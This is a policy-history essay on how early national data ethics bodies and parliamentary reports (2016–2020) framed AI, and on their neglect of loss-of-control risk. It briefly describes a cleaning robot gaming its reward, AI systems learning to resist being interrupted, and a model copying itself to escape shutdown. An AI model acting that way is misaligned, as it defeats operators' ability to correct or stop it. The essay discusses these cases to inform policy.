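# How early national data ethics bodies framed AI, 2016 to 2020, and what they left out

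## What the data ethics bodies were and how to read their view of AI

Between 2016 and 2020, several governments set up councils, commissions and centres to advise them on the ethics of data and artificial intelligence (AI). These data ethics bodies could usually make recommendations but not regulate. The UK opened its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2018, and the responsible minister described it as the first of its kind in the world, according to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018). By then, Germany had appointed a sixteen-member Data Ethics Commission and given it a year to report. The European Commission, Denmark, Singapore, Japan and China had similar groups or soon set them up.

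Most of these bodies worked on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or who sees which advertisement. They asked whose data went into a decision and whether anyone could explain the result. They seldom asked whether an AI system might come to act in ways that nobody could correct. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covered that question under its own heading, "Loss-of-control risk assessment". It is hard to tell why the earlier bodies seldom raised it. Members may have judged the danger remote, or nobody may have asked them about it. The word "data" in the names of so many of these bodies may also have led them to focus on other questions.

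### Data ethics starts from data

The founding academic definition of data ethics comes from *What is Data Ethics?* (2016), by the Oxford philosophers Floridi and Taddeo. The paper introduced fourteen articles that grew out of a December 2015 workshop on the research agenda of the Alan Turing Institute, then Britain's new national centre for data science. It defined data ethics as the branch of ethics that studies moral problems related to data, algorithms and the corresponding practices. Data covers everything from generation and recording to sharing and use. Algorithms include AI, artificial agents, machine learning and robots. Practices range from programming and hacking to professional codes.

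The definition therefore included machines that act from the start, but as something that happens to data. Floridi and Taddeo described the history of computer ethics as a series of changes in "level of abstraction", meaning the features of a thing that an analyst chooses to examine. (An engineer examines a car's weight and materials, a customer perhaps only its colour.) In the 1960s the subject was the professional duties of the people who designed and used computers. In the mid-1980s it became the computer itself, after 2000 it became information, and data ethics then moved the focus to data. At that level, they wrote, labels such as "robo-ethics" and "machine ethics" miss the point, because the trouble comes from what the hardware does with software and data. They conceded that the step from information to data was "probably more semantic than conceptual".

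Whether or not the step was only semantic, it shaped the agenda. Under data, Floridi and Taddeo put profiling, the re-identification of individuals in large datasets, and discrimination against groups. Under practices they put consent, privacy and secondary use. Their opening page lists the gradual reduction of human involvement, "or even oversight", among the pressing issues, and their paragraph on algorithms mentions growing autonomy. But the questions they raised about autonomy were who answers for unforeseen consequences, how to audit an algorithm, and whether its results discriminate or promote anti-social content. They did not ask whether people could still stop the system. The case against "robo-ethics" is also weaker than it looks. A robot's hardware may well be morally uninteresting, but an autonomous system, which chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one,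 raises questions that inspecting its data will not settle, beginning with who can interrupt it.

Policymakers used the term "data ethics" more loosely than philosophers did. Hasselbalch (2019), in *Making sense of data ethics*, found no shared definition in European policymaking, where the term had become more common during the reform of data protection law. She had taken part in that policymaking as a member of both the Danish government's expert group and the European Commission's. Her own account starts from data about people, but it is more political than the philosophers' and concerns the power that companies and states gain by holding that data.

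Germany's Data Ethics Commission also treated AI as part of data ethics. *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wendehorst, 2021), a presentation by the commission's co-chair, lists three levels: the ethics of handling personal data, the ethics of handling data in general, and the ethics of data together with data-driven technologies. AI appears at the third level, as an example of an algorithmic system. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, similarly describes AI in general terms as technology that detects patterns in data and makes predictions from them. It covers only "narrow" systems built for one task, although a few paragraphs earlier it mentions public disquiet about AI "itself deciding to do dangerous and problematic actions".

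The European Commission offered a different starting point in 2018, when it defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions, with some degree of autonomy, to achieve specific goals. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) quotes the passage. A reader who starts from this definition soon asks what happens when a system takes the wrong actions, while one who starts from pattern detection is led to bias and privacy. Neither definition is false or dictates an agenda, but each makes some questions seem central and others exotic.

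### What a frame is, and where to look for one

Political scientists use the term "frame" for this kind of choice about what a problem is, what causes it, who is harmed and who should act. The usual reference is Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Entman illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the experimenters described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

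Entman's more relevant point for the data ethics bodies is that most frames "are defined by what they omit as well as include", because drawing attention to one part of a subject draws it away from others. Ulnicane and colleagues applied a similar idea to 49 AI policy documents from the European Union and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018. They treated policy frames as stories about what is wrong and how to fix it, and argued that analysts should also look for what is left out.

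However, a report's omissions can be misleading evidence of what a committee considered. Entman located frames in four places (the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture), and these need not match. A committee can discuss a risk at length and not mention it in its report. Entman also criticised researchers who count words without considering how prominent they are. For example, one sentence in a list of recommendations may matter more than ten in an annex.

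Five features of a body are better evidence of its view of AI than its choice of words alone. The first is the mandate, which records what the sponsor wanted to know. The German government gave its commission guiding questions that defined the parameters of the report, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission* page. It would be unfair to blame the members for not answering a question outside those limits, though one can ask why the government set them there. The second is the list of themes, which shows how a body, or the ministry behind it, divided the mandate into areas of work. In the UK, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) proposed six areas in its consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), starting with targeting and ending with intellectual property.

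Membership matters because people tend to notice the problems they were trained to look for. DCMS wanted a board with expertise in data science, ethics, law, economics, regulation and public communication, as well as moral or religious thinkers. The German commission drew on science, politics and industry and included privacy and consumer advocates, as the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information noted. Some people also sat on more than one body, which makes agreement between those bodies weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Christiane Woopen, the German commission's other co-chair, had chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies since 2017, according to the University of Cologne's *The Data Ethics Commission Presents Its Opinion to the German Federal Government*.

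A body's time horizon is the period over which it expects its advice to matter, which is different from its deadline for giving that advice. Germany's commission had one year to write, but that is little evidence of how far ahead it could look. DCMS asked the UK Centre to deal with short-term issues, particularly those causing public anxiety, and to anticipate longer-term ones that required immediate action. On paper, the Centre's horizon was therefore long enough to include more capable AI systems.

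The last feature is the method of gathering evidence. DCMS listed expert panels, roundtables, consultations, commissioned research, citizens' juries and regular polling. These are good ways to learn what people value and what already worries them, but learning how a system behaves when its operators try to change or halt it takes technical tests on the system itself. A body that relies mainly on consultation will tend to hear about harms that people have already experienced.

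### Three meanings of control

Official texts from these years use the word "control" often and in at least three different senses, so a search for it would exaggerate how much the bodies focused on any one of them.

One is a person's control over their own data. DCMS meant this when it raised "fundamental questions around the ownership or control of personal data". A customer exercises this control when she obtains her records from one company and reuses them with another, as the UK's Data Protection Act gave her a right to do.

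Another is a human decision-maker's control over a single automated decision. DCMS asked, under the heading of transparency, when and how far people should "retain human control over decision-making". Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined the same idea in EU policy, where calls for ethical AI often became calls for human control over automated decisions. In a typical case, software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps caseworkers decide whether to follow up a call to the child welfare hotline. The caseworker makes the decision, but caseworkers have felt tempted to move their own estimates of risk towards the software's, so they can have less control than the procedure suggests.

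The remaining meaning of "control" is society's ability to correct or stop an AI system. If a model copied itself to other machines, switching off the original would no longer end its activity. Neither a right of access to personal data nor an official's power to overturn individual decisions would help with that. DCMS's consultation paper does not use "control" in this sense. Its discussion of autonomous systems, under liability, is about who should be responsible when things go wrong.

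AI researchers call the failure of this last kind of control "loss of control", meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. More formal definitions are recent and vary in strictness. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition, which requires that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. The loosest of the three, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), covers any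 case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

What counts as an omission depends on how strict the definition is. Under the strictest wording, almost no discussion of anything short of catastrophe in a 2018 document would qualify, while under the loosest, a remark about unpredictable algorithms might. The plain definition falls between them. It requires that the system go against what its operators want and that attempts to correct it fail, but it doesn't require a disaster. An official in 2018 could have understood it without any of the later vocabulary.

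Control over single decisions and control over AI systems are also less separate than the definitions suggest. The International AI Safety Report describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems' judgement. A caseworker who defers to a score gives up one decision, but if every agency defers and none keeps staff who could do the work unaided, a formal power to overrule the software is of little use. Strictly, this falls outside the plain definition until the systems begin to act against their operators' intentions. Still, a body that worried about over-reliance on automated decisions had identified part of the larger problem, and it is fair to ask whether it went on to address the rest in its reports.

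People were already publicly discussing the danger that advanced AI could pose to humanity. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the same danger. In 2015 Bill Gates publicly wondered why more people were not afraid (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The data ethics bodies could have addressed the concern, even if only to reject it, as many informed people did. Ulnicane and colleagues, for example, call the statements of Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk "alarmist".

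### The bodies and their sponsors

The bodies differed in how close they were to the governments they advised. In *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems (Part 2)*, Pykett describes a way of sorting such institutions by whether they sit inside or outside government and whether they are independent or under its control. The UK Centre is hard to place on the second measure, because DCMS promised independent advice but also sponsored the Centre, made its chair accountable to the Secretary of State and expected its work to consider the government's priorities. The German commission operated on its own authority, but the two ministries that had asked for its advice ran its secretariat.

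| Body | Sponsor | Type | Years of activity | Main output on data or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies | European Commission | Standing independent group | Since the 1990s | Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems, March 2018 |
| Conference toward AI Network Society (Japan) | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | Expert conference convened by a ministry | From 2016 | Draft guidelines for AI research and development, July 2017 |
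| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK) | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Standing advisory centre, accountable to a minister | 2018 to 2024; announced November 2017 | Review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, November 2020 |
| Expert Group on Data Ethics (Denmark) | Danish government | Temporary expert group | 2018 | Recommendations on data ethics, November 2018 |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI (EU) | European Commission | Temporary expert group | June 2018 to July 2020 | Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, April 2019 |
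| Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data (Singapore) | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Advisory council | From 2018 | Advice on the Model AI Governance Framework, first published January 2019 |
| Data Ethics Commission (Germany) | Interior and justice ministries | Temporary independent commission | September 2018 to October 2019 | Opinion with 75 recommendations, October 2019 |
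| Data Ethics Council (Denmark) | Danish government | Standing council | From 2019 | Opinions and guidance on data ethics |
| National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (China) | Ministry of Science and Technology | Expert committee under a ministry | From 2019 | Governance principles for AI, June 2019 |

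## The first official reports, 2016 to 2018: long-term risk considered and set aside

Before most of these bodies existed, officials and legislators had written about machines more capable than people. Four documents appeared between October 2016 and April 2018, one from the White House, one from the European Parliament and two from the British Parliament. All four raise the possibility of such machines and then turn to other matters. The reasons for doing so varied, and some were much better than others.

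### The White House: the same policies either way

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is the most careful of the four. The council coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. Before it reported, the White House held five public workshops and collected 161 written responses. One workshop, in June 2016, dealt with safety and control, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on long-term risks from AI.)

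The council distinguished narrow AI, such as translation software, from general AI, a "notional future" system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It explained how a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, and so on, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. In the worst case, people would lose control of their destiny or die out. The council added that many researchers instead expected intelligent systems to work as helpers and teammates.

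The report concluded that concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", for two main reasons. The consensus among private-sector experts was that general AI was at least decades away, and the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, the report recommended that the government address the security, privacy and safety risks already present and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

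The claim about timing was weaker than it sounded. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser and the US Chief Technology Officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would broadly match human intelligence in the next 20 years, or before 2036. But the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more. Both estimates can be right only if very little of the probability falls before 2036 and a great deal of it falls in the four years after.

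The council had reason to consider such surveys highly uncertain. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took four decades. One large review found that technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin toss. But if long-range forecasts are that poor, "not for decades" deserves no more trust than "soon". The council's footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries from now. In February 2026 a government minister, Lord Leong, told the House of Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026).

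The argument from identical policies is better because it does not depend on a date. If the right policy is the same on either view, nobody needs to settle which view is correct. The council's discussion of safety and control gives this argument some support. It draws on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper whose running example is a cleaning robot. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque, and so earn the reward without cleaning up. Anyone who solves this problem for a cleaning robot has probably learnt something about much more capable machines.

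People who worried about long-term risk were content with the approach. MIRI called the result "very promising". A few days before the report came out, Baum (2016) had already urged people in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to stop debating which threat was more serious and to tackle both.

Even so, the argument underrates the risk of starting late. Suppose it takes L years to work out how to control general AI, and general AI arrives in T years. A government that starts at once is too late only if T is less than L. A government that waits d years is too late if T is less than L + d, so waiting increases its chance of being too late by the probability that T falls between L and L + d. The council noted that major advances in computer science have taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety methods also take 15 years, a ten-year delay from 2016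 makes the difference between being ready and being too late if general AI arrives between 2031 and 2041. Someone could agree that general AI was very unlikely before 2036 and still think it fairly likely in that window, as many of the surveyed researchers apparently did.

The council's advice partly passes this test, since the council wanted research on longer-term capabilities to begin straight away. Its 23 recommendations reflect that commitment less strongly. One is for the government to prioritise basic and long-term AI research in general, and another is for AI and safety professionals to work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering. None is for work on controlling general AI.

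The council also wanted officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI. Researchers had suggested milestones such as a robot as good as a person at routine housework, or a program that could learn to translate English into Spanish and apply the skill to Chinese and French, or to writing poetry in Russian. Large language models now easily do the translation and the poetry. But the recommendations don't cover what the government should do once a milestone is reached. They also rely on companies to keep officials informed, although the council foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive.

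### The House of Commons: control as a problem of testing

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* came out on 12 October 2016, the same date as the White House covering letter. The committee had opened its inquiry that March, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

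General AI takes up one paragraph of the introduction. The committee noted that nobody had built it and that experts disagreed about whether it could be built and when. It then quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". None of the committee's recommendations mentions general AI. The closest thing to a reason is a comment by the interim chair, Tania Mathias, in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), that AI "has some way to go" before it resembles the robots of *Star Wars*.

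The committee had found problems of control in systems much simpler than those in films, so the comparison with films was beside the point. The committee's chapter on ethics opens, under the heading "Safety and Control", with how to verify that a system works as intended. Engineers normally test a product before release, but a system that goes on learning afterwards may no longer behave as it did in the test. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the committee that "no clear paths exist" for checking such systems.

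The committee also reported that Google DeepMind and academics at Oxford were working on a "kill switch". A system that earns rewards by finishing a task loses them whenever someone stops it, so it may learn to avoid being stopped. The researchers wanted people to be able to interrupt a system repeatedly without teaching it to resist. If a system did learn to resist, its operators would have lost control of it, whether or not it was generally intelligent. The committee mentioned the work as a sign of progress in verification and asked for nothing further.

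The committee turned to bias later in the chapter. It described how Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and heard that a system trained mostly on white faces will have more trouble recognising others. It doubted whether designers were giving such problems enough attention. Ritchie and colleagues put bias first in their summary of the report, but the committee put verification first in its list of ethical issues and gave it four numbered paragraphs, compared with three for bias. In 2016, then, a British parliamentary committee treated control and bias as parts of one subject.

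The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had also heard from people who studied extreme risks. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) from May that year lists a joint submission by four organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute appeared in person. Although he was an expert on threats to humanity, the committee used his evidence mainly on transparency, privacy and governance. Its chapter on ethics quoted him on why nobody fully understood the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, on the privacy of patients' data and on Britain's strength in research.

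The four organisations had proposed a "Warnock-Style" commission, after the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. The committee adopted the general idea and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public. Its remit, which was easily broad enough to include loss of control, was to examine "recent and potential developments" and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress.

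The committee wanted to delay only sector-wide rules, and judged that scrutiny should begin at once. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because an inquiry can change direction as it learns, while heavy regulation at that stage could stifle innovation, as the industry group techUK warned. But the approach depended on someone setting up the inquiry. The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposal on 21 October 2016, and the government's response followed in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. In November 2017, ministers announced an advisory body called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose name emphasised data. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that Baroness Harding was still asking ministers in January 2026 for a commission like Warnock's, this time on superintelligence.

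### The European Parliament: a shortened warning

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, asked the European Commission to propose legislation. It opens with recitals, "whereas" clauses that give the grounds for the resolution. One recital concerns AI that surpasses human intellect, and it changed a good deal between the original draft and the final vote. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, prepared that draft, dated May 2016, for the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs.

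| Point | Draft, May 2016 (recital I) | Resolution, February 2017 (recital P) |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing human intellectual capacity | A possibility | A possibility |
| When | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Preparation | The danger arises "if not prepared for" | Absent |
| Control | A possible challenge to humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" | Absent |
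| Destiny and survival | Perhaps a challenge to both | Absent |

The cut left a recital stating that AI might one day be more intelligent than people, without explaining why that would matter or what to do about it. Parltrack (2016), a site that follows the Parliament's documents, lists a milder alternative proposed in committee in October 2016. This amendment would have replaced "prepared for" with "closely monitored" and placed the danger "at some future point", but kept the references to control, destiny and survival.

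Adopted recitals do not include reasons for deletions, so the motive can only be inferred. Members may have thought "a few decades" impossible to defend, or the survival of the species out of place in a text about liability for robots. Doubt about the date explains the new wording on timing but not the removal of the clause on control, since a loss of control would be no less serious if it happened later.

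Some of the concern survived elsewhere in the resolution. The European Parliament considered it essential to guarantee that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times", a demand far stronger than anything in the White House or Commons recommendations. It also called for research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of AI. Without the warning, though, the resolution no longer identified the danger that would have given the demand for control a definite meaning. In the adopted text, that demand appears in the same paragraph as a concern that children and elderly people might become emotionally attached to robots.

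Members thought it right to begin with civil liability, the rules on who pays for damage, "in view of the stage reached" in the development of robotics and AI. Injuries caused by robots were a practical problem for the courts. Members also recognised that a robot which learns from its own experience may behave in ways nobody could foresee, which makes it hard to say who is at fault. But liability law helps most when victims can claim and defendants can pay. The harm in the original recital was the end of the species, which would leave nobody to do either. The recital's words "if not prepared for" were also an argument for acting early, which Parliament did not address in adopting a gradual approach.

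The first academic comparison of these reports was *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), by Cath, Wachter and colleagues, including Floridi and Taddeo, who had defined data ethics the year before. It examined the White House and Commons reports together with the European Parliament's, as it stood before the final vote. It found that all three dealt adequately with various ethical, social and economic topics, but lacked an overarching political vision and a long-term strategy for developing a "good AI society". "Long-term" in the paper refers to the direction a society takes with AI, and control was not picked out as the main gap. The criticism is fair, but governments could have met it in full without considering machines that people cannot stop.

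### The House of Lords: "out of kilter with reality"

The White House had treated superintelligence as a problem for later. *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in April 2018, was more dismissive. The committee wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". In a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, it said its members had discussed a world without work and machines that far surpass human abilities, but believed the "real opportunities and risks" to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

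The committee focused on algorithmic bias, data protection, privacy and the dominance of a few large technology companies. It proposed a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them. It also heard a good deal about Britain's competitive position. Ritchie and colleagues mention evidence that investment in AI was limited compared with the United States and China, and that China and India were ahead in computer science education. Such evidence bears on whether Britain can keep up with other countries, but not on how capable AI will become or whether people will be able to correct it.

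Within a day, the Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a commentary from a British think tank, objected to the judgement and complained about what the committee had left out. It cited Hawking against the suggestion that only a fantasist would fear superintelligent machines. His opinion proves little, since he was a physicist and many AI researchers disagreed with him. But the Lords' passage also rests on assertion. It gives neither a probability nor a date, and it treats mass unemployment and superintelligence as a single exaggeration, although someone could easily expect one and doubt the other.

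A stronger argument for the committee's position is that ministers and officials can pursue only so many problems, and each hour spent on a speculative danger is an hour not spent helping people whom an unfair algorithm is already harming. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American foreign policy institute, argued along these lines before the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. It called claims of imminent superintelligence speculative and technically disputed, and warned leaders against diverting resources because of them. A later Lords committee similarly dismissed the government's "apocalyptic concerns" as exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*.

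How far this argument applies depends on the proposal. A new international agency, the Carnegie Endowment's example, would take years of diplomacy, and a government might reasonably want firm evidence before starting. Research grants, a small team to follow what laboratories are building, or a duty on companies to report it would cost far less and would also produce better evidence. A committee that finds a danger too uncertain to act on has good reason to fund work that reduces the uncertainty, particularly when the danger is severe and preparation is slow.

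The Lords were right that bias and privacy needed attention in 2018, and a modest programme on controlling AI need not have taken much attention from either. In January 2026 the House scheduled a debate on how ministers would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". In its briefing, the House of Lords Library noted that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

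## The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2017 to 2021

Before British ministers announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the 2017 Autumn Budget, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had asked for a standing commission on AI, and several learned societies had called for a body to oversee the use of data. In its June 2018 consultation paper, DCMS traced the Centre to the calls for a data body, citing a Conservative manifesto commitment on data ethics and three earlier reports: one on data governance by the British Academy and the Royal Society, and one each on big data by the Royal Statistical Society and the Commons committee. The committee's report on robotics and AI, which proposed the commission, appears only in an annex of background reading.

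Annex B lists fourteen reports and initiatives, all of them British. Judging by their titles, four are about data and two about automation and jobs. None comes from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that studied extreme risks, although those institutes had given evidence to the Commons committee two years earlier. The annex includes the Commons and Lords reports, which both raised the possibility of machines more capable than people but did not pursue it. An official who relied on these sources would have had little reason to return to it.

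### The mandate

DCMS asked the Centre to analyse and anticipate gaps in the rules on data and AI, agree and articulate best practice, and advise ministers on where to act. The Centre would not regulate, because the department thought Britain already had a strong network of regulators. DCMS also believed that it is often the applications of AI, "not the technologies themselves, that require governance", and gave the example of financial rules on the use of algorithms in trading.

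This approach, called use-based governance, sets rules for particular applications of AI rather than for the underlying technology. It works well when the harm comes from the application. An unfair credit score, for instance, is a matter for the financial regulator. It is less clear which regulator would deal with a system whose capabilities make it dangerous regardless of its intended use.

DCMS proposed six themes for the Centre's first projects. Targeting covered the use of insights into people's behaviour, which can produce helpful recommendations but can also manipulate people. Fairness covered algorithms that reinforce the biases in past data, and transparency covered decisions that are hard to explain. Under data access, DCMS wanted organisations to share more data, and it had already committed the Centre to developing frameworks for sharing it. The other two themes were liability,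 and intellectual property and ownership.

The paper mentions autonomous systems only under liability and raises human control only as a question under transparency. It also mentions, under intellectual property, AI that produces innovations without human input. In the two places where DCMS described machines working without people, it asked who is responsible when an autonomous system goes wrong and who owns what an AI system invents. Both are proper legal questions for a government to ask, but they concern the aftermath and assume that the system has finished or that someone has been able to stop it.

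The Centre's mandate allowed longer-term work. DCMS wanted it to look out for new technologies and to respond to distant problems that needed prompt action. But the criteria for choosing projects favoured near-term problems. They gave priority to projects based on their effect on innovation and public trust, and on their urgency, which the department illustrated with "current concerns amongst the public or business". A danger that few people had yet thought about would score poorly on trust and urgency, even if early preparation was the best response to it.

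The draft terms of reference also required the Centre to take account of the economic effects of its advice, including "the UK's attractiveness as a place to invest". DCMS warned that over-regulation would stifle innovation, and called it an ethical imperative to avoid constraining innovation by accident. It wanted advice proportionate to the risks, but did not ask the Centre to pay special attention to harms that would be severe or hard to reverse. The economic duty would have made it harder for the Centre to recommend limits on what companies could develop. It need not have kept loss of control off the agenda, since investors gain nothing from systems that their operators cannot stop.

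### What the respondents wanted

The consultation ran for twelve weeks and drew 104 responses, according to SCL. DCMS also collected views at roundtables hosted by bodies such as the Confederation of British Industry, the trade association techUK and the consumer group Which?.

Businesses feared that the proposals put too much weight on ethics and too little on innovation. They asked for company guidance, sector-specific frameworks, and voluntary codes rather than more regulation. Charities, campaign groups and academics feared that a body with close links to industry might be unable to challenge unethical practice. Sector regulators welcomed the Centre's work on best practice because technology was changing too quickly for them to keep up with the ethical problems it raised. Academics and small businesses complained that a lack of data was holding back AI research and innovation.

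The individual responses also dealt mostly with practical matters. Evans (2018), writing for the charity Money and Mental Health, thought properly regulated data analysis could help vulnerable consumers. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) stressed regulation and called for a new code of practice, while the British Academy and Royal Society wanted public dialogue to be a more prominent part of the Centre's role. The Academy of Medical Sciences (2018) asked for a clear remit that did not overlap with those of the many existing bodies. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already worked with DCMS on the plans, so an authority on personal data was among the institutions closest to the Centre from the start.

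Many respondents wanted the Centre to begin with problems that needed immediate action, such as data monopolies, predictive algorithms in policing, data analytics in political campaigns and bias in automated recruitment. The six themes had widespread support, and the proposed additions included privacy, consent and the future of work. Respondents broadly accepted all three functions, but a small number worried that trying to anticipate the harms of future technologies might lead the Centre to recommend rules that stifled innovation. DCMS noted the concern and kept anticipation as a central part of the Centre's role.

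The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, argued most explicitly for leaving advanced AI to others. In *Consultation response*, Hall and Ordish (2018) advised the Centre to concentrate on "standard" problems that AI might make worse but had not created. One example was product liability law, which left consumers unsure of compensation if faulty software injured them. They also asked whether a doctor who interpreted a faulty algorithm's recommendation with due care should remain liable for the misdiagnosis. They feared that the Centre would neglect such problems in favour of less imminent ones, such as whether the law should treat autonomous systems as "novel" agents. They added that several institutes, including the Alan Turing Institute and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, were already working on the more futuristic aspects of AI, such as artificial general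 intelligence (AGI).

This was reasonable advice for a new body with few staff, since a small organisation can usually do more good on subjects that others aren't already studying. But the institutes on the list were research bodies, and the Centre's job was to be the government's authoritative source of advice. DCMS undertook to reply to the Centre's substantive recommendations within six months. University institutes had no such undertaking, so they could study AGI for years without ministers having to say what they would do about it. Hall and Ordish's example also concerns the legal status of autonomous systems. Whether people can correct those systems or switch them off is a separate question, which a committee could still want answered even if it agreed that legal personhood for machines was a distraction.

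DeepMind and the Leverhulme Centre both responded to the consultation, and either might well have asked for work on long-term safety. DeepMind's researchers had worked on making AI systems safe to interrupt. DCMS recorded no request for long-term safety work in its summary of the responses, but it grouped the points by theme without naming the organisations that made them, so a request from only one or two respondents could easily have been left out. The summary is therefore better evidence of what officials thought they had to answer than of everything experts told them.

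The department published the final terms of reference in November 2018 with few changes. It dropped setting high-level ethical principles from the Centre's list of tasks. It also changed the criteria for choosing projects, which helped longer-term work slightly by letting the Centre also prioritise projects that would "identify and anticipate longer term challenges". But the chair had to agree each year's work programme with the Secretary of State, and the government had already chosen the first two large projects.

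The Centre's chair was Roger Taylor, who also chaired Ofqual, England's exams regulator. The DCMS minister told the House of Lords that the board would include the fertility scientist Lord Winston, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford. Rock and the bishop had both sat on the Lords AI committee, whose report that April had set superintelligence aside. They knew the subject well, and they had already endorsed a judgement about which risks were worth pursuing.

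### The reviews of online targeting and bias

In the 2018 Autumn Budget, the government commissioned two reviews, one of how companies use data to shape people's experiences online and one of bias in algorithmic decisions. The Centre, formally an advisory committee of DCMS, later summarised both in a review of its first two years.

The Centre's review of online targeting, published in February 2020, covered personalised advertising and the systems that recommend content on social media. The Centre examined their effects on personal autonomy and vulnerability, on democracy and society, and on discrimination, and found that nobody could properly hold the large platforms to account for these effects. The *AI Barometer*, the Centre's survey of AI risks and opportunities, sets out the review's main recommendations (CDEI, 2020). The Centre recommended that the government's planned regulator for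 online harms oversee targeting and require platforms to assess and explain the effects of their systems. It also recommended that platforms keep public archives of political adverts and of adverts for jobs, credit and housing, give independent researchers secure access to important data, and give users more control over what they see.

Recommendation systems select what millions of people see without a person approving each choice, so the Centre was examining autonomous systems in wide use. It recommended giving the regulator clear powers to gather information and audit algorithms, and focusing oversight more on systems and processes than on categories of content. The Centre wanted these powers so that outsiders could see how platforms influenced their users, but they would also have been useful well beyond advertising. A government worried about losing control of AI would want similar powers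 over the companies developing it. The Centre said ministers adopted the spirit of its recommendations in the draft Online Safety Bill.

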